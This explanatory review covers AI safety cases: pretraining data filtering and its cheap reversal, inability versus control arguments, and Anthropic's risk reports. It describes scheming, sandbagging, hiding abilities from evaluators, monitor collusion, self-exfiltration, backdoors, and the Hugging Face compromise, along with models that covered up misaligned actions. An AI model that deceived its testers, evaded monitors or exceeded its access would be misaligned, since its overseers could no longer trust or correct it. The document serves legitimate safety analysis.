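O'Brien and colleagues filtered more thoroughly. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed between 8% and 9% of documents. The filtered models scored no better than chance on one form of a test of relevant knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about the missing subjects, which was more than ten times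 the resistance of safeguards added after training.

Filtering may also become more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, handled medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 when whole documents were removed. The token filter slightly reduced knowledge of biology, which is closely related to medicine, but had no noticeable effect on more distant subjects.

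These results show that filtering can make a model ignorant, but an inability argument also requires the ignorance to last. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested this on models that learn patterns in proteins. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. On one test, filtered models improved with size only 36% as much as unfiltered models on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. Further training on the missing data then restored the lost performance on the main tests, for at most about $80 of computing time.

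The filter's effect was also uneven. Most of the loss in performance on viral proteins came from a single family of viruses, and some other families showed almost none. A developer who reported only the average could claim an inability that did not hold for the virus of concern.

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the safeguard in O'Brien and colleagues' language models would also cost less than $100 in computing time. This is compatible with the finding of strong resistance, because 10,000 training steps is a large number only compared with earlier safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues agree that it is not much in absolute terms, and argue that the real obstacle is obtaining good data. The harmless research dataset they used and its accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to create, and a dangerous dataset might be harder to assemble. The $100 estimate assumes that the attacker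 already has suitable data and knows how to train a model.

In the protein models, the cost of recovery rose with model size. If it rose in direct proportion, a model a thousand times larger would cost about $80,000 to restore. This extrapolation is very rough, and language models may behave differently, but that amount would be well within the budget of the attacker that OpenAI imagined. On present evidence, filtering supports the claim that people who lack data, money or expertise could not make the model dangerous, but not the broader claim that nobody could.

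A filtered model can also use knowledge that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models answered questions well when given the relevant text. They point out that a person who can find such text may not gain much from the model. Adding another safeguard reduced this weakness, but no defence they tested withstood a combination of attacks.

Filtering also makes a model less useful, because the missing knowledge often has legitimate uses. A developer that keeps the weights private can reduce this loss by giving trusted users a separate source of the information, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest, but it then depends on control over who gets access. With open weights, legitimate researchers lose the knowledge along with everyone else, unless they pay to restore it.

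Some harms do not depend on facts that a developer can remove. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise scientific knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as willingness to comply with harmful requests. If so, filtering would be a poor defence against scheming.

Hacking may also be a difficult case for filtering. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot said it had removed cyber-related data from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro while keeping general coding skills, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). Those coding skills are also useful for attacks. OpenAI's retrained model failed at cybersecurity tasks mostly because of general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too soon. A developer could fix these without hacking data, so filtering may restrict hacking less than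 it restricts biology.

Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This aim concerns marginal risk, so a dangerous model could satisfy it if a more dangerous one already existed.

### Dangers that control may miss

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objects that control research focuses on the wrong danger. He expects early systems of roughly human ability to pose much less risk than the far more capable systems that follow. Control is supposed to let developers safely use the early systems to help work out how to align their successors. He thinks the most likely failure, which requires no scheming, is that the early systems produce alignment research that looks convincing but is wrong. The developer then believes the problem is solved, builds the more capable system and loses control of it.

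He thinks this is likely because alignment research is hard to check. Training rewards systems for work that evaluators like, so if evaluators make predictable mistakes, systems learn to produce work that exploits those mistakes. The same system could make real discoveries in fields where success is obvious and still produce worthless alignment research. METR found a contrast between AI agents' work on easily verified projects and their strategic judgement, which fits part of this account.

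The importance of the objection depends on how the risk divides between the two stages. Suppose there is a 10% chance that early systems cause a catastrophe by deliberate subversion and, if they do not, a 50% chance that later systems cause one. The total risk is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%

If the early risk is 10% and the later risk is 50%, the total risk is 55%. Perfect control of the early systems would reduce the total to 50%, while lowering the later risk to 40% would reduce it to 46%. If the early risk were instead 40% and the later risk 10%, the total would be 46%, and perfect control of the early systems would reduce it to 10%.

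Buck Shlegeris, a leading proponent of control, accepts that it has limits but does not think they justify giving it less than about a fifth of all AI safety research effort. He thinks it is clearly valuable to stop early systems from escaping or sabotaging research on a large scale. He also counts getting useful research from a scheming system as part of control, although most work so far has focused on preventing sudden catastrophes. In his view, control is one way to make the situation safer and was never meant to be a complete plan.

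Other defenders argue that early systems might only have to help build trustworthy systems good enough to take over safety research from people, rather than solve the alignment of superintelligence directly. Some add that control can guard against any worst-case behaviour, whether or not the system is scheming. These replies answer the charge that control is useless for later stages, but handing over research still requires someone to recognise good alignment work, which is the step Wentworth doubts.

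Critics also worry that control could make matters worse. Developers could use controlled systems to speed up the creation of superintelligence as much as safety research. Control might also prevent the small disasters that would persuade people to slow down. Shlegeris replies that the first concern applies to almost anything that gives developers more options. Another commenter suggests that controlled systems could help researchers produce convincing evidence of the danger.

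Wentworth's objection concerns research priorities, and a control argument can be sound even if he is right. Bad research advice does not refute a safety case meant to show only that a system will not escape or sabotage its developer. An argument that a system is unable to scheme also fails to rule out such advice. A developer who wanted to cover the failure Wentworth describes would have to list reliance on flawed safety research among the unacceptable outcomes and argue separately that its staff would catch the flaws.

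## How can one safety case use inability for some threats and control for others?

An AI system's abilities rarely advance evenly. A coding agent may be skilled enough to sabotage software but still be of little help to someone trying to build a weapon. A developer can therefore write one safety case that uses inability arguments for the threats the system is far too weak to pose and control arguments for the rest. Combining the conclusions is harder, because the arguments share premises and the total risk from all the threats must stay within one acceptable limit.

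### Choosing an argument for each threat

Clymer and colleagues divide the work of writing a safety case into six steps. The developer:

1. describes the whole system and the proposed deployment;
2. breaks the claim "no catastrophe" down into specific unacceptable outcomes, such as the weights leaving the company's servers;
3. justifies the assumptions that do not depend on how the AI behaves, such as that outsiders cannot steal the weights;
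4. divides the system into small subsystems, for instance an agent and the model that monitors it;
5. estimates the risk that a subsystem causes an unacceptable outcome by itself;
6. estimates the risk that several subsystems cause one together.

The developer chooses between inability and control mainly in the fifth step. For an AI system acting without a malicious user, Clymer and colleagues split the risk into the probability that the system makes a competent attempt at a catastrophe during the deployment window and the probability that an attempt then succeeds before the developer catches one. Inability can lower either probability. If the system is too capable for an inability argument, the developer turns to control. Isolation might stop an attempt from starting, and monitoring might catch one that does start.

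Imagine a company that wants to deploy a coding agent for a year and accepts a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. It has listed three threats:

| Threat | Argument | Reason for the choice | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping someone build a weapon | Inability | The system scores 12% on proxy tasks, where 40% would be dangerous | 0.02% |
| Theft of secrets by the agent | Control | The agent can already do this if nothing restricts it | 0.05% |
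| Code sabotage by the agent | Control | The agent succeeds in some tests and is improving | 0.02% |

The residual risks add up to 0.09%, which leaves 0.01% for everything else. The company uses an inability argument only for the threat with a wide margin. If the weapons score were 33%, the margin would be thin and a control argument would be the better choice.

The company also has to decide how much of the 0.1% to allot to each threat. An equal split is simple but ignores severity. Aviation regulators use a grid with five levels of likelihood and five of severity, in which worse outcomes have to be less likely. Clymer and colleagues recommend the same principle for AI. A weapon that could kill thousands should therefore get a smaller share than a theft that mainly causes financial loss.

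Shares this small mostly rest on judgement. By the 3/n rule, a developer relying only on failed attempts would need about 15,000 in a row to support a figure of 0.02%, even if the system or its user had just one chance to cause harm.

The next task is to record which premises each argument needs:

| Premise | Weapon assistance | Theft of secrets | Code sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests bring out the system's full ability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
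| The red team is good enough at finding strategies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The results hold for the whole year | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody can steal the weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| The safeguards run everywhere | No | Yes | Yes |
| The monitors are trustworthy | No | Yes | Yes |

Theft of the weights would defeat only the two control arguments, but if the tests understate the system's ability, all three arguments are in doubt. The control arguments depend on those tests too, because the red team often uses the system itself to carry out its attacks. If the system holds back during these attacks, the safeguards look better than they are.

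### When to switch from inability to control

A developer that uses an inability argument needs a measurement to determine when to stop relying on it. In the example, a model that can score above 40% would be dangerous. If weak elicitation and sampling error could together make the measured score 10 points too low, the company can no longer use inability once that score reaches 30%.

Work on the safeguards has to start much earlier. Suppose they take five months to build and test, the company runs the proxy tasks every three months, and the score rises by 2 points a month. In the worst case, the score crosses the trigger for starting work just after a test, so the company doesn't notice for three months and then needs another five. The score could rise by 16 points in those eight months, so the trigger should be 14%. A system that scores 12% is 28 points below the danger level but only a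 month away from the trigger.

This calculation assumes steady progress. Balesni and colleagues point out that some abilities seem to appear abruptly as models grow. They suggest testing at regular intervals of general capability, measured for example by the computing power used in training, so that a large jump doesn't fall between two tests. They would also investigate any unexpected drop or levelling off in a larger model's scores on dangerous tasks, since this could be a sign of sandbagging. The company should therefore look into a weapons score that stays at 12% while the system gets better at everything else, even if it never reaches the trigger.

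Control arguments also need triggers, such as a successful red-team attack, a rising miss rate in simulated attacks or a breach of the security protecting the weights. The developer has fewer options when one of these occurs, because a failed control argument leaves only better safeguards, tighter restrictions, withdrawal or a claim about the system's intentions. Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors continuously monitor whether a safety case still holds, and that certification end immediately if new evidence invalidates it.

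### Three attempts at one threat

Balesni and colleagues work through a fictional case, with invented results, in which a developer tries to argue from inability to scheme, then from inability to do harm, then from control. The developer wants to use an agent internally to prepare training data for specialised models, such as one that converts a partner's invoices into spreadsheets. The agent can complete tasks that would take a research engineer six to eight hours. The threat is that the agent deliberately corrupts this data so that a partner's model later misdirects payments.

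The developer first tries to show that the agent cannot scheme. It trains the underlying model on a random half of the scheming tests and evaluates it on the other half. The model does well on most tests of scheming in plain view and shows a basic ability to disguise its reasoning. The argument fails because people would not always watch the agent's reasoning when it is in use, so it could scheme unnoticed.

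Next, the developer tries to show that the agent could not cause the harm, but this argument fails by a wide margin. The model succeeds at many sabotage tests, and when evaluators tell the agent to carry out the attack in a simulation of the deployment, it succeeds about half the time. The developer can still use that success rate in the control argument.

The developer needs three attempts to make the control argument work. A weaker, trusted monitor misses subtle attacks. A monitor as capable as the agent understands more, but the developer has to assume that it might cooperate with the agent, and the red team shows that the two together could defeat the safeguards. In the third version the developer adds a separate check on the agent's internal activity. The automated monitoring now misses 1% of attacks, human reviewers fail to recognise 0.5% of the attacks that it flags, and half of the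 undetected attacks fail because of the agent's own mistakes. The chance that an attack succeeds is

(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.005) × 0.5 ≈ 0.75%

In the example, a judge accepts the 0.75% figure for this threat, but Balesni and colleagues do not explain why it is low enough. It is 7.5 times the 0.1% limit that Clymer and colleagues use as an illustration, although corrupted invoices may be less serious than a catastrophe.

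The 0.75% figure also assumes that the agent attacks. To lower it to 0.1%, the developer would have to argue that the chance of an attack is below about 13%, which is a claim about the agent's intentions. Balesni and colleagues include such evidence only as support. They imagine putting the agent in 1,000 situations that would tempt a misaligned system, and it acts safely in 99.9% of them. Their outline puts the rate of misbehaviour at no more than 0.1%. But if the agent faced each situation once, it failed once in 1,000 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.47% at the usual 95% level. Even with an exact rate for such situations, the developer would not know how likely the agent is to attack at some point during a year.

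The agent might also make more than one attempt. Clymer and colleagues consider a developer that withdraws its systems the first time it catches one attempting a catastrophe. If attempts are independent, the chance that one succeeds before the developer catches any is

P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)]

In the example, the safeguards catch about 98.5% of attacks, 0.75% succeed, and the remaining 0.75% fail unnoticed. The formula again gives about 0.75%, so repeated attempts barely raise the chance of success as long as the developer does shut the agent down. Clymer and colleagues warn that attempts are not fully independent, because a system that fails unnoticed may learn something about the safeguards. They suggest giving the system a generous number of practice attempts before measuring its success rate.

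Balesni and colleagues do not let the red team train the agent against the check on its internal activity, because they think the defenders could not then pass the test. The developer instead relies on separate capability tests, which suggest that the agent could not learn to evade the check. The 0.75% figure also assumes that the agent fails at half of its undetected attacks. If a better agent succeeded at 90% of them, the figure would rise to about 1.35%, even if the safeguards worked equally well. A developer that has moved to control therefore still has to track what the system can do. Balesni and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody had validated such internal checks in the way their example requires.

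The example covers only one threat. In their outline of the full case, Balesni and colleagues infer that the overall risk is acceptable if no single threat poses an unacceptable risk. This does not follow if the limit applies to the combined risk. Five threats at 0.08% each are all below a 0.1% limit, but together they could add up to 0.4%.

### Two arguments for one threat

A safety rule can let a developer choose between inability and control. In 2023 Anthropic committed to specific measures to secure its models' weights if the models became able to survive and replicate on the internet. Clymer and colleagues support this standard by arguing that AI systems are probably safe if either they cannot replicate by themselves, or their weights are secure and the developer monitors their actions on its servers well enough.

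Rules of this kind are easier to check than a long safety case, and they specify when the developer must switch from an inability argument to a control argument. Once a system passes the replication tests, the developer must have both security and monitoring in place. But the developer can satisfy the rule with either argument alone, so the rule provides only as much assurance as that argument.

A developer that makes both arguments gets more assurance, because the threat goes unaddressed only if both fail:

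P(at least one holds) = 1 − P(inability fails) × P(control fails | inability fails)

Suppose a developer is 90% confident that its system cannot replicate and 85% confident in its security and monitoring. If the two arguments fail independently, the chance that at least one holds is 1 − 0.1 × 0.15 = 98.5%. But they may well not be independent, because if the system can replicate despite failing the tests, the tests have understated its ability, and the developer may have designed its monitoring for a weaker system. If confidence in control would then drop to 50%, the chance that at least one argument holds is 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 95%.

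One argument for each of two threats works very differently. Suppose that every argument has a 10% chance of failing:

| Arrangement | If failures are independent | If the arguments always fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Two arguments for one threat: chance that both fail | 1% | 10% |
| One argument for each of two threats: chance that at least one fails | 19% | 10% |

Two arguments about the same threat can back each other up, but shared weaknesses remove that benefit. If each argument covers a different threat, neither is a backup for the other. Shared weaknesses then make it less likely that at least one argument fails, but if one does, the other fails too.

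A safety case that contains both inability and control arguments can easily look more robust than it is. In the three-threat example, the monitoring that guards against theft does not back up the claim about weapons unless it also covers customers' questions about weapons. The developer could extend the monitoring to those questions, but would then have to build and run safeguards that the inability argument had made unnecessary. The extension is most worthwhile if the harm would be severe and the margin is shrinking.

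### Adding up the risk

The three threats in the example leave a total risk of

0.02% + 0.05% + 0.02% = 0.09%

If the figures are correct, their sum can't be lower than the chance that at least one of the harms happens, however closely the threats are linked. Clymer and colleagues give an exact rule that avoids counting overlaps twice, but its result is almost the same for probabilities this small.

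However, the company estimated all three figures on the assumption that its tests had revealed the system's full ability. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the system hid its abilities in testing, and that in this case the total risk is 9%, a hundred times higher:

| Threat | Risk if the tests were accurate | Risk if the system hid its abilities | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon assistance | 0.02% | 4% | 0.060% |
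| Theft of secrets | 0.05% | 3% | 0.080% |
| Code sabotage | 0.02% | 2% | 0.040% |
| Total | 0.09% | 9% | 0.18% |

The total is

0.99 × 0.09% + 0.01 × 9% ≈ 0.18%

The case is now well over its 0.1% limit, and half of the risk comes from a possibility that the developer considers only 1% likely. Separate arguments can fail together, and a developer who checks them one at a time will not see this, because each team could honestly report that its own threat was within its share.

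The company could try to show that hidden abilities are less likely. To get below 0.1% this way alone, it would have to reduce the 1% to about 0.11%. Current evidence, such as AISI's exercise with two sandbagging models, doesn't come close to supporting that figure.

The company could also limit the damage if the tests were wrong. Suppose it adds filters that remove 95% of the risk of weapon assistance, whether or not the system hid its abilities. The total risk falls to about 0.12%, which is still too high. If the company also halves the chance of hidden abilities to 0.5%, the total falls to about 0.097%. Neither measure is enough alone, so the case now uses both inability and control for the weapons threat.

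The developer should repeat this calculation for every premise that supports more than one argument. Clymer and colleagues propose a similar method for monitors. The developer assigns a probability to each combination of models that might misbehave, and assumes that the misbehaving models cause as much harm as they can. If there is a 0.2% chance that the monitor guarding against both theft and sabotage is untrustworthy, and the risk from those two threats would then be 5%, this adds 0.01 percentage points to the total risk and uses up the whole original reserve.

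### Threats that cross categories

Threats can overlap even when a developer puts them in separate categories. A developer may argue that its system lacks the knowledge to help someone build a biological weapon, but the system might steal confidential biological research and pass it to that person. The inability argument for weapons then depends on the control argument for theft, although the table of premises doesn't show this link.

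Similarly, an agent that sabotages code could disable the monitoring that protects the company's secrets. Balesni and colleagues also consider an AI system that corrupts its successor's training data. The harm might appear only after the deployment window has closed, when the developer is relying on a different safety case.

The developer can deal with such threats by tracing each route from beginning to end. In the weapons example, the agent has to steal the research, get it out of the company and find someone who can use it. Blocking any one step blocks the route, so a combined threat is not necessarily more likely than a simple one. But it needs its own entry in the list, with its own share of the risk, because neither the weapons team nor the security team would otherwise count it.

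Many copies of a system may also be able to do together what one cannot do alone. Clymer and colleagues describe three ways this could happen:

- Copies could pool their knowledge. The developer might test one copy and correctly find that it cannot develop a biological weapon, while a thousand copies could. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring how the quality of the copies' work changes as their number rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000.
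- Copies could attack simultaneously. A developer who shuts everything down after catching one attempt is then too late. If 100 copies each have an independent 0.75% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 53%.
- Copies that run hospitals or electricity grids could threaten to stop working. Shutting them down would then cause some of the damage that the developer wanted to prevent.

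Such coordination would usually require a lot of communication between copies, so Clymer and colleagues suggest monitoring that communication and estimating the chance that many illicit messages go unnoticed. This is a control argument about the copies as a group, and the developer needs it even if each copy is too weak to be dangerous on its own.

### Where does the system end?

All of this assumes that the developer knows what counts as one system, which Long (2026) disputes in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*. Long explains that in conventional safety engineering, designers start by drawing a boundary around the parts of the world that belong to the system, usually the parts they control. If they draw it too narrowly, nobody deals with some of the risks they are responsible for, and if they draw it too widely, they have to answer for risks they cannot influence.

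Long argues that applying these methods to advanced AI immediately raises the same unsolved scientific problems that researchers study in agent foundations, a theoretical field concerned with what agents are and how they reason. In a safety case, engineers also usually consider only the conditions that the system was designed for, and focus on harm from intended use instead of deliberate misuse. Neither limit suits the example, because an inability argument has to cover every realistic setting and the weapons threat is deliberate misuse.

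Where the agent's boundary lies affects what a developer should fix after an incident. In *Agent-Boundary Uncertainty*, Autio (2026) discusses the incident in which OpenAI's models compromised systems at Hugging Face, and notes that the models had pooled discoveries across test runs that were supposed to be independent. Autio asks whether the agent was the model's weights, one running copy, a copy with its tools and memory, or the whole group of copies that communicated with each other.

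If runs share information, 300 failed attempts are not 300 independent pieces of evidence, and the success rate of a single isolated run may be weak evidence of what the group can do. An inability argument could therefore be correct for one copy but not apply to the system the developer has deployed.

Safety cases are still possible despite this objection. Autio proposes asking which boundary matters causally for evaluating the AI and intervening in what it does, instead of looking for the one true agent. A developer can test a single copy, a copy with all its tools, and a group of copies on the same infrastructure, then check whether one run affects another. If the results differ, the safety case should use the boundary that gives the highest risk. This is practical for connections the developer knows about, but developers may not know about all of them. OpenAI, for example, had believed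 that its runs were separate.

### Threats nobody listed, and the opposing case

The company in the example set aside 0.01% for threats missing from its list. No test can measure this risk, but past experience can indicate whether the reserve is reasonable. Suppose the company reviews ten serious near misses and finds that three came from routes it had not listed. If the same proportion applied to catastrophes, the listed threats would make up only 70% of the risk, so a listed risk of 0.09% would imply a total of about 0.13%. The reserve would need to be about four times as large.

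A very weak system gives some protection against threats that nobody thought of, because it probably can't carry those out either. A developer who argues inability separately for each threat loses that general protection. A system that cannot help with weapons but can do most office work might be dangerous in a way that neither part of the case covers. General safeguards, such as a quick shutdown, may help with an unexpected threat, but only if someone notices the threat in time.

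The people who write a safety case have trouble finding what it omits. Clymer and colleagues cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who warns that safety cases often leave out important considerations and that evaluators may not notice. In a 2009 review of a Royal Air Force Nimrod crash, Charles Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", so that evaluators would focus on how a system could fail.

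Clymer and colleagues propose adding a risk case, written by outside experts, to the safety case, so that the AI system is in effect on trial. The two sides would respond to each other several times and meet in person, and the evaluators would then decide based on both documents. They model this process on the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration, where outside experts deliberate, members of the public can often take part, and the committee votes.

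Unlike a red-team exercise, a risk case challenges the whole safety argument as well as the safeguards. In the example, the opposing team could accept all three estimates and still defeat the safety case by pointing out that they depend on the same tests. The team could also describe how stolen research could lead to a weapon. The teams responsible for individual threats have less reason to look for either problem.

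An opposing team needs enough access to the company to make specific objections, and the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's case had little. The team also needs to estimate how likely its scenarios are. A list of conceivable disasters has no end, and evaluators need to know which would push the total risk over the limit. This work takes time and money, and developers have little reason to pay for a strong case against their own products. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators fund capable red-team organisations, so that experts put at least as much effort into the risk case as into the safety case.

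## What do published risk reports rest on?

Between October 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic published four assessments of the risk that its own models might act on goals nobody intended and so help cause a catastrophe. METR reviewed three of them. Anthropic's argument changed as the models became more capable. It never relied on inability or control alone, and much of its evidence concerns what the models are inclined to do. But since early 2026, that evidence has depended on the claim that the models are unable to deceive the people who test and monitor them.

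### From the 2025 pilot to Mythos Preview

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first assessment, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for a requirement that the company's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, might later impose. They assessed the risk that the deployed models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, would take misaligned actions that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe, and rated it "very low, but not fully negligible".

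For each route to catastrophe, Anthropic (2025) stated how much reassurance came from the models' general capabilities, their goals and values, the company's ability to detect and respond to dangerous behaviour, and factors specific to that route. Evidence about capabilities supports an inability argument, evidence about goals and values supports a trustworthiness argument, and evidence about detection and response supports a control argument. Anthropic focused on models working inside the company or a major government, where it expected them to have the most powerful access.

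Anthropic found its evidence strongly reassuring about plans that would need long, reliable work and evasion of detection, and less reassuring about one-off actions. A model's unreliability protects much better against sabotage that takes many steps than against a single damaging act. For example, a hypothetical model that gets away with each step of a plan 90% of the time would complete a 20-step plan only about 12% of the time.

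Anthropic also meant the assessment to cover future models within a specified scope, which is safe only if the scope excludes large gains in capability. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low and cited Opus 4's limited capabilities.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, arranges its argument as numbered claims, and the first two are trustworthiness claims. Claim 1 concerns prior expectations and draws on experience with earlier models, what training rewards, and how difficult researchers found it to deliberately produce a coherently or subtly misaligned model. Claim 2 rests on an alignment assessment, in which Anthropic found no dangerous coherent goals and only limited misalignment tied to particular contexts.

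Claim 3 is that the model could not undermine that assessment, partly because it was unreliable at complex tasks. This is an unusual inability claim because it concerns the model's ability to fake evidence that it is trustworthy, rather than its ability to cause the harm. If Claim 3 is false, the model may still be harmless, but Anthropic can learn little from its good behaviour.

METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", though it found several subclaims weak without more analysis and experiments. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. Evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested there was more to find. METR recommended deeper work on evaluation awareness and on misaligned reasoning that a model disguises. It also said it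 would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic did not have that evidence when it decided to release the model.

In April 2026 Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview, a more capable model that it gave only to certain customers and used heavily for its own work. The company's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) has separate sections on the abilities a deceptive model would need, including reasoning without leaving a readable trace, keeping secrets, and acting carefully and decisively. Anthropic concluded that the model had no dangerous coherent goals and was not skilled enough at deception to invalidate the evidence. But the company had seen the model take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, and in rare cases earlier versions had actively covered up what they did.

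Anthropic rated the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The newsletter article *The Safety Tests Are Breaking* notes that Anthropic also called the model its best-aligned so far. The two statements are compatible, because a developer can improve its models' conduct with every release and still see the risk rise. Suppose a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one, but its greater ability and access make each misbehaviour five times as likely to cause serious harm. The risk is then two and a half times as high.

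Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control, questioned how much the Mythos Preview assessment could show. Anthropic had argued that it would probably have detected any coherent misalignment in the model. Redwood considered the assessment's weakness tolerable for now because a catastrophe from models at this level already seemed unlikely. That reason will not apply to much stronger models.

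| Assessment | Inability | Control | Trustworthiness | Stated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | Limited general capabilities | Detection and response | Evidence about goals and values | Very low, not fully negligible |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Cannot undermine the alignment assessment | Internal monitoring and security | Prior expectations and the alignment assessment | Very low, not negligible |
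| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Too weak at deception to invalidate the evidence | Mitigations already in place | No dangerous coherent goals | Very low, but higher than before |
| Mythos 5 and "Model 2", August 2026 | No strong covert capabilities | Harm likely to be caught and mitigated | Severe hidden misalignment unlikely | Low |

### Eight routes and eight claims

The August 2026 report is much longer, at 186 pages, and also covers automated research and chemical and biological weapons. It describes the situation on 15 July. Anthropic's most capable model at that date, which it called Model 2, was slightly stronger overall than Mythos 5, and Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

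For misalignment, Anthropic considers eight routes by which a model could cause catastrophic harm:

- holding back effort across safety research in general, or sabotaging particular pieces of it;
- planting backdoors in code that would help future misaligned models, or poisoning those models' training data;
- copying itself out of the company and operating independently, or running persistently inside the company without permission;
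- undermining research at other well-resourced AI developers, or decisions within major governments.

All eight require intent, and Anthropic excludes honest mistakes and careless code. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that this leaves out harm a model causes incidentally while pursuing something else. He cites the failures at OpenAI that led up to the compromise of Hugging Face. He thinks most of the harm there was incidental, including damage to the company's own training pipeline. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case made much the same objection with examples from ordinary software.

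Within those limits, Anthropic defines misalignment broadly. A computation inside the model is misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave). The computation does not need to be observable. A model that schemes silently and then gives a harmless answer counts as misaligned, so tests of outputs alone cannot show that misalignment is absent.

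The company then divides misalignment into three kinds. Known misalignment is any that it has reason to think exists. Unknown pervasive misalignment would affect behaviour across a wide range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it. Unknown context-dependent misalignment appears only under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind,

remaining harm = P(it occurs) × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of that harm not mitigated

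and the total is the sum of the three. Mowshowitz calls this an accounting identity. It is true by definition and gives no reason to think the total is small. The reasons have to come from the eight claims:

| Claim | Type of argument |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Inability |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Trustworthiness: the misbehaviour seen so far mostly serves the assigned task |
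| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Trustworthiness |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Trustworthiness, with some inability: a model would have to get many things right |
| 5. The company would probably mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Control |
| 6. It is somewhat likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Control |
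| 7. The threat modelling is sufficient | None of these: every other claim needs it |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Control, plus a judgement that few people would have the motive |

The argument depends on different claims for each of the three kinds of misalignment. Anthropic has observed known misalignment, so the argument there depends on the harm being small and on mitigation. For unknown pervasive misalignment, the argument depends almost entirely on Claim 3, that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist. The control claim that backs up Claim 3 is the weakest in the report, and Mowshowitz doubts even this weak claim. He reasons that if such misalignment exists, Anthropic has failed to detect it and so has probably not mitigated it either.

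Several arguments support Claim 3. Earlier Claude models came from similar training and showed no severe pervasive misalignment. When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the results were obvious. Anthropic also thinks it very unlikely that a model would misbehave in use without having shown similar behaviour in training, and it has tested its alignment assessment against evaluation awareness. Similar arguments support Claim 4, but they are weaker because rare behaviour leaves less evidence. Mowshowitz considers them thin, and adds that a model might misbehave only when it is confident that nobody is testing it. Such a model would count as "context-dependent" and would be about the most dangerous kind possible.

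### Why so much depends on covert capabilities

Anthropic uses "covert capabilities" to mean a model's ability to intentionally undermine the oversight that the company relies on to evaluate the model's behaviour and limit harm. Claim 1 therefore means that the models could not plan and carry out damage without leaving signs, which leaves open whether they could do damage.

Anthropic tested several component skills and found that the models were generally poor at complicated reasoning without writing it down, keeping relevant matters out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and choosing when to misbehave. Mowshowitz is sceptical of some of the evidence but thinks the claim is probably true for now, and he expects it to become less true.

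He also notes that, by Anthropic's own account, many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. This is because they rest on the inference that there is probably no hidden plot, since neither monitoring nor alignment tests have detected one. The strength of that inference depends on how likely the monitoring and tests were to detect a plot if there was one.

Suppose that before testing there is a 5% chance that a model has severe hidden misalignment, and that a model without it always passes. If the model has no strong covert capabilities, the tests would miss the misalignment 5% of the time. A clean result then lowers the chance of misalignment to

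(0.05 × 0.05) / (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95) ≈ 0.26%

If the model does have strong covert capabilities, the tests might miss the misalignment 80% of the time, and the same clean result lowers the chance of misalignment only to about 4%. If the developer is 90% sure of Claim 1, the average miss rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 80% = 12.5%, and the chance of misalignment after a clean result is about 0.65%. That is two and a half times what it would be if the developer were certain of Claim 1, given the same test result.

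This calculation assumes that covert skill and misalignment are unrelated. They may well be linked, because covert skill is more useful to a misaligned model than to an aligned one, and training might strengthen both. If they are linked, the clean result is even weaker evidence.

Claim 1 is also hard to test, because a model that is good at hiding its abilities might hide that skill too, by sandbagging on the tests meant to measure it. Training on demonstrations restored the abilities of AISI's two sandbaggers, and evaluators could use it here for some of the skills. Training a model to answer hard questions without written reasoning is simple enough, but demonstrating skilful concealment over a long piece of work is much harder, because the demonstrator would have to be as good at it as the model might be.

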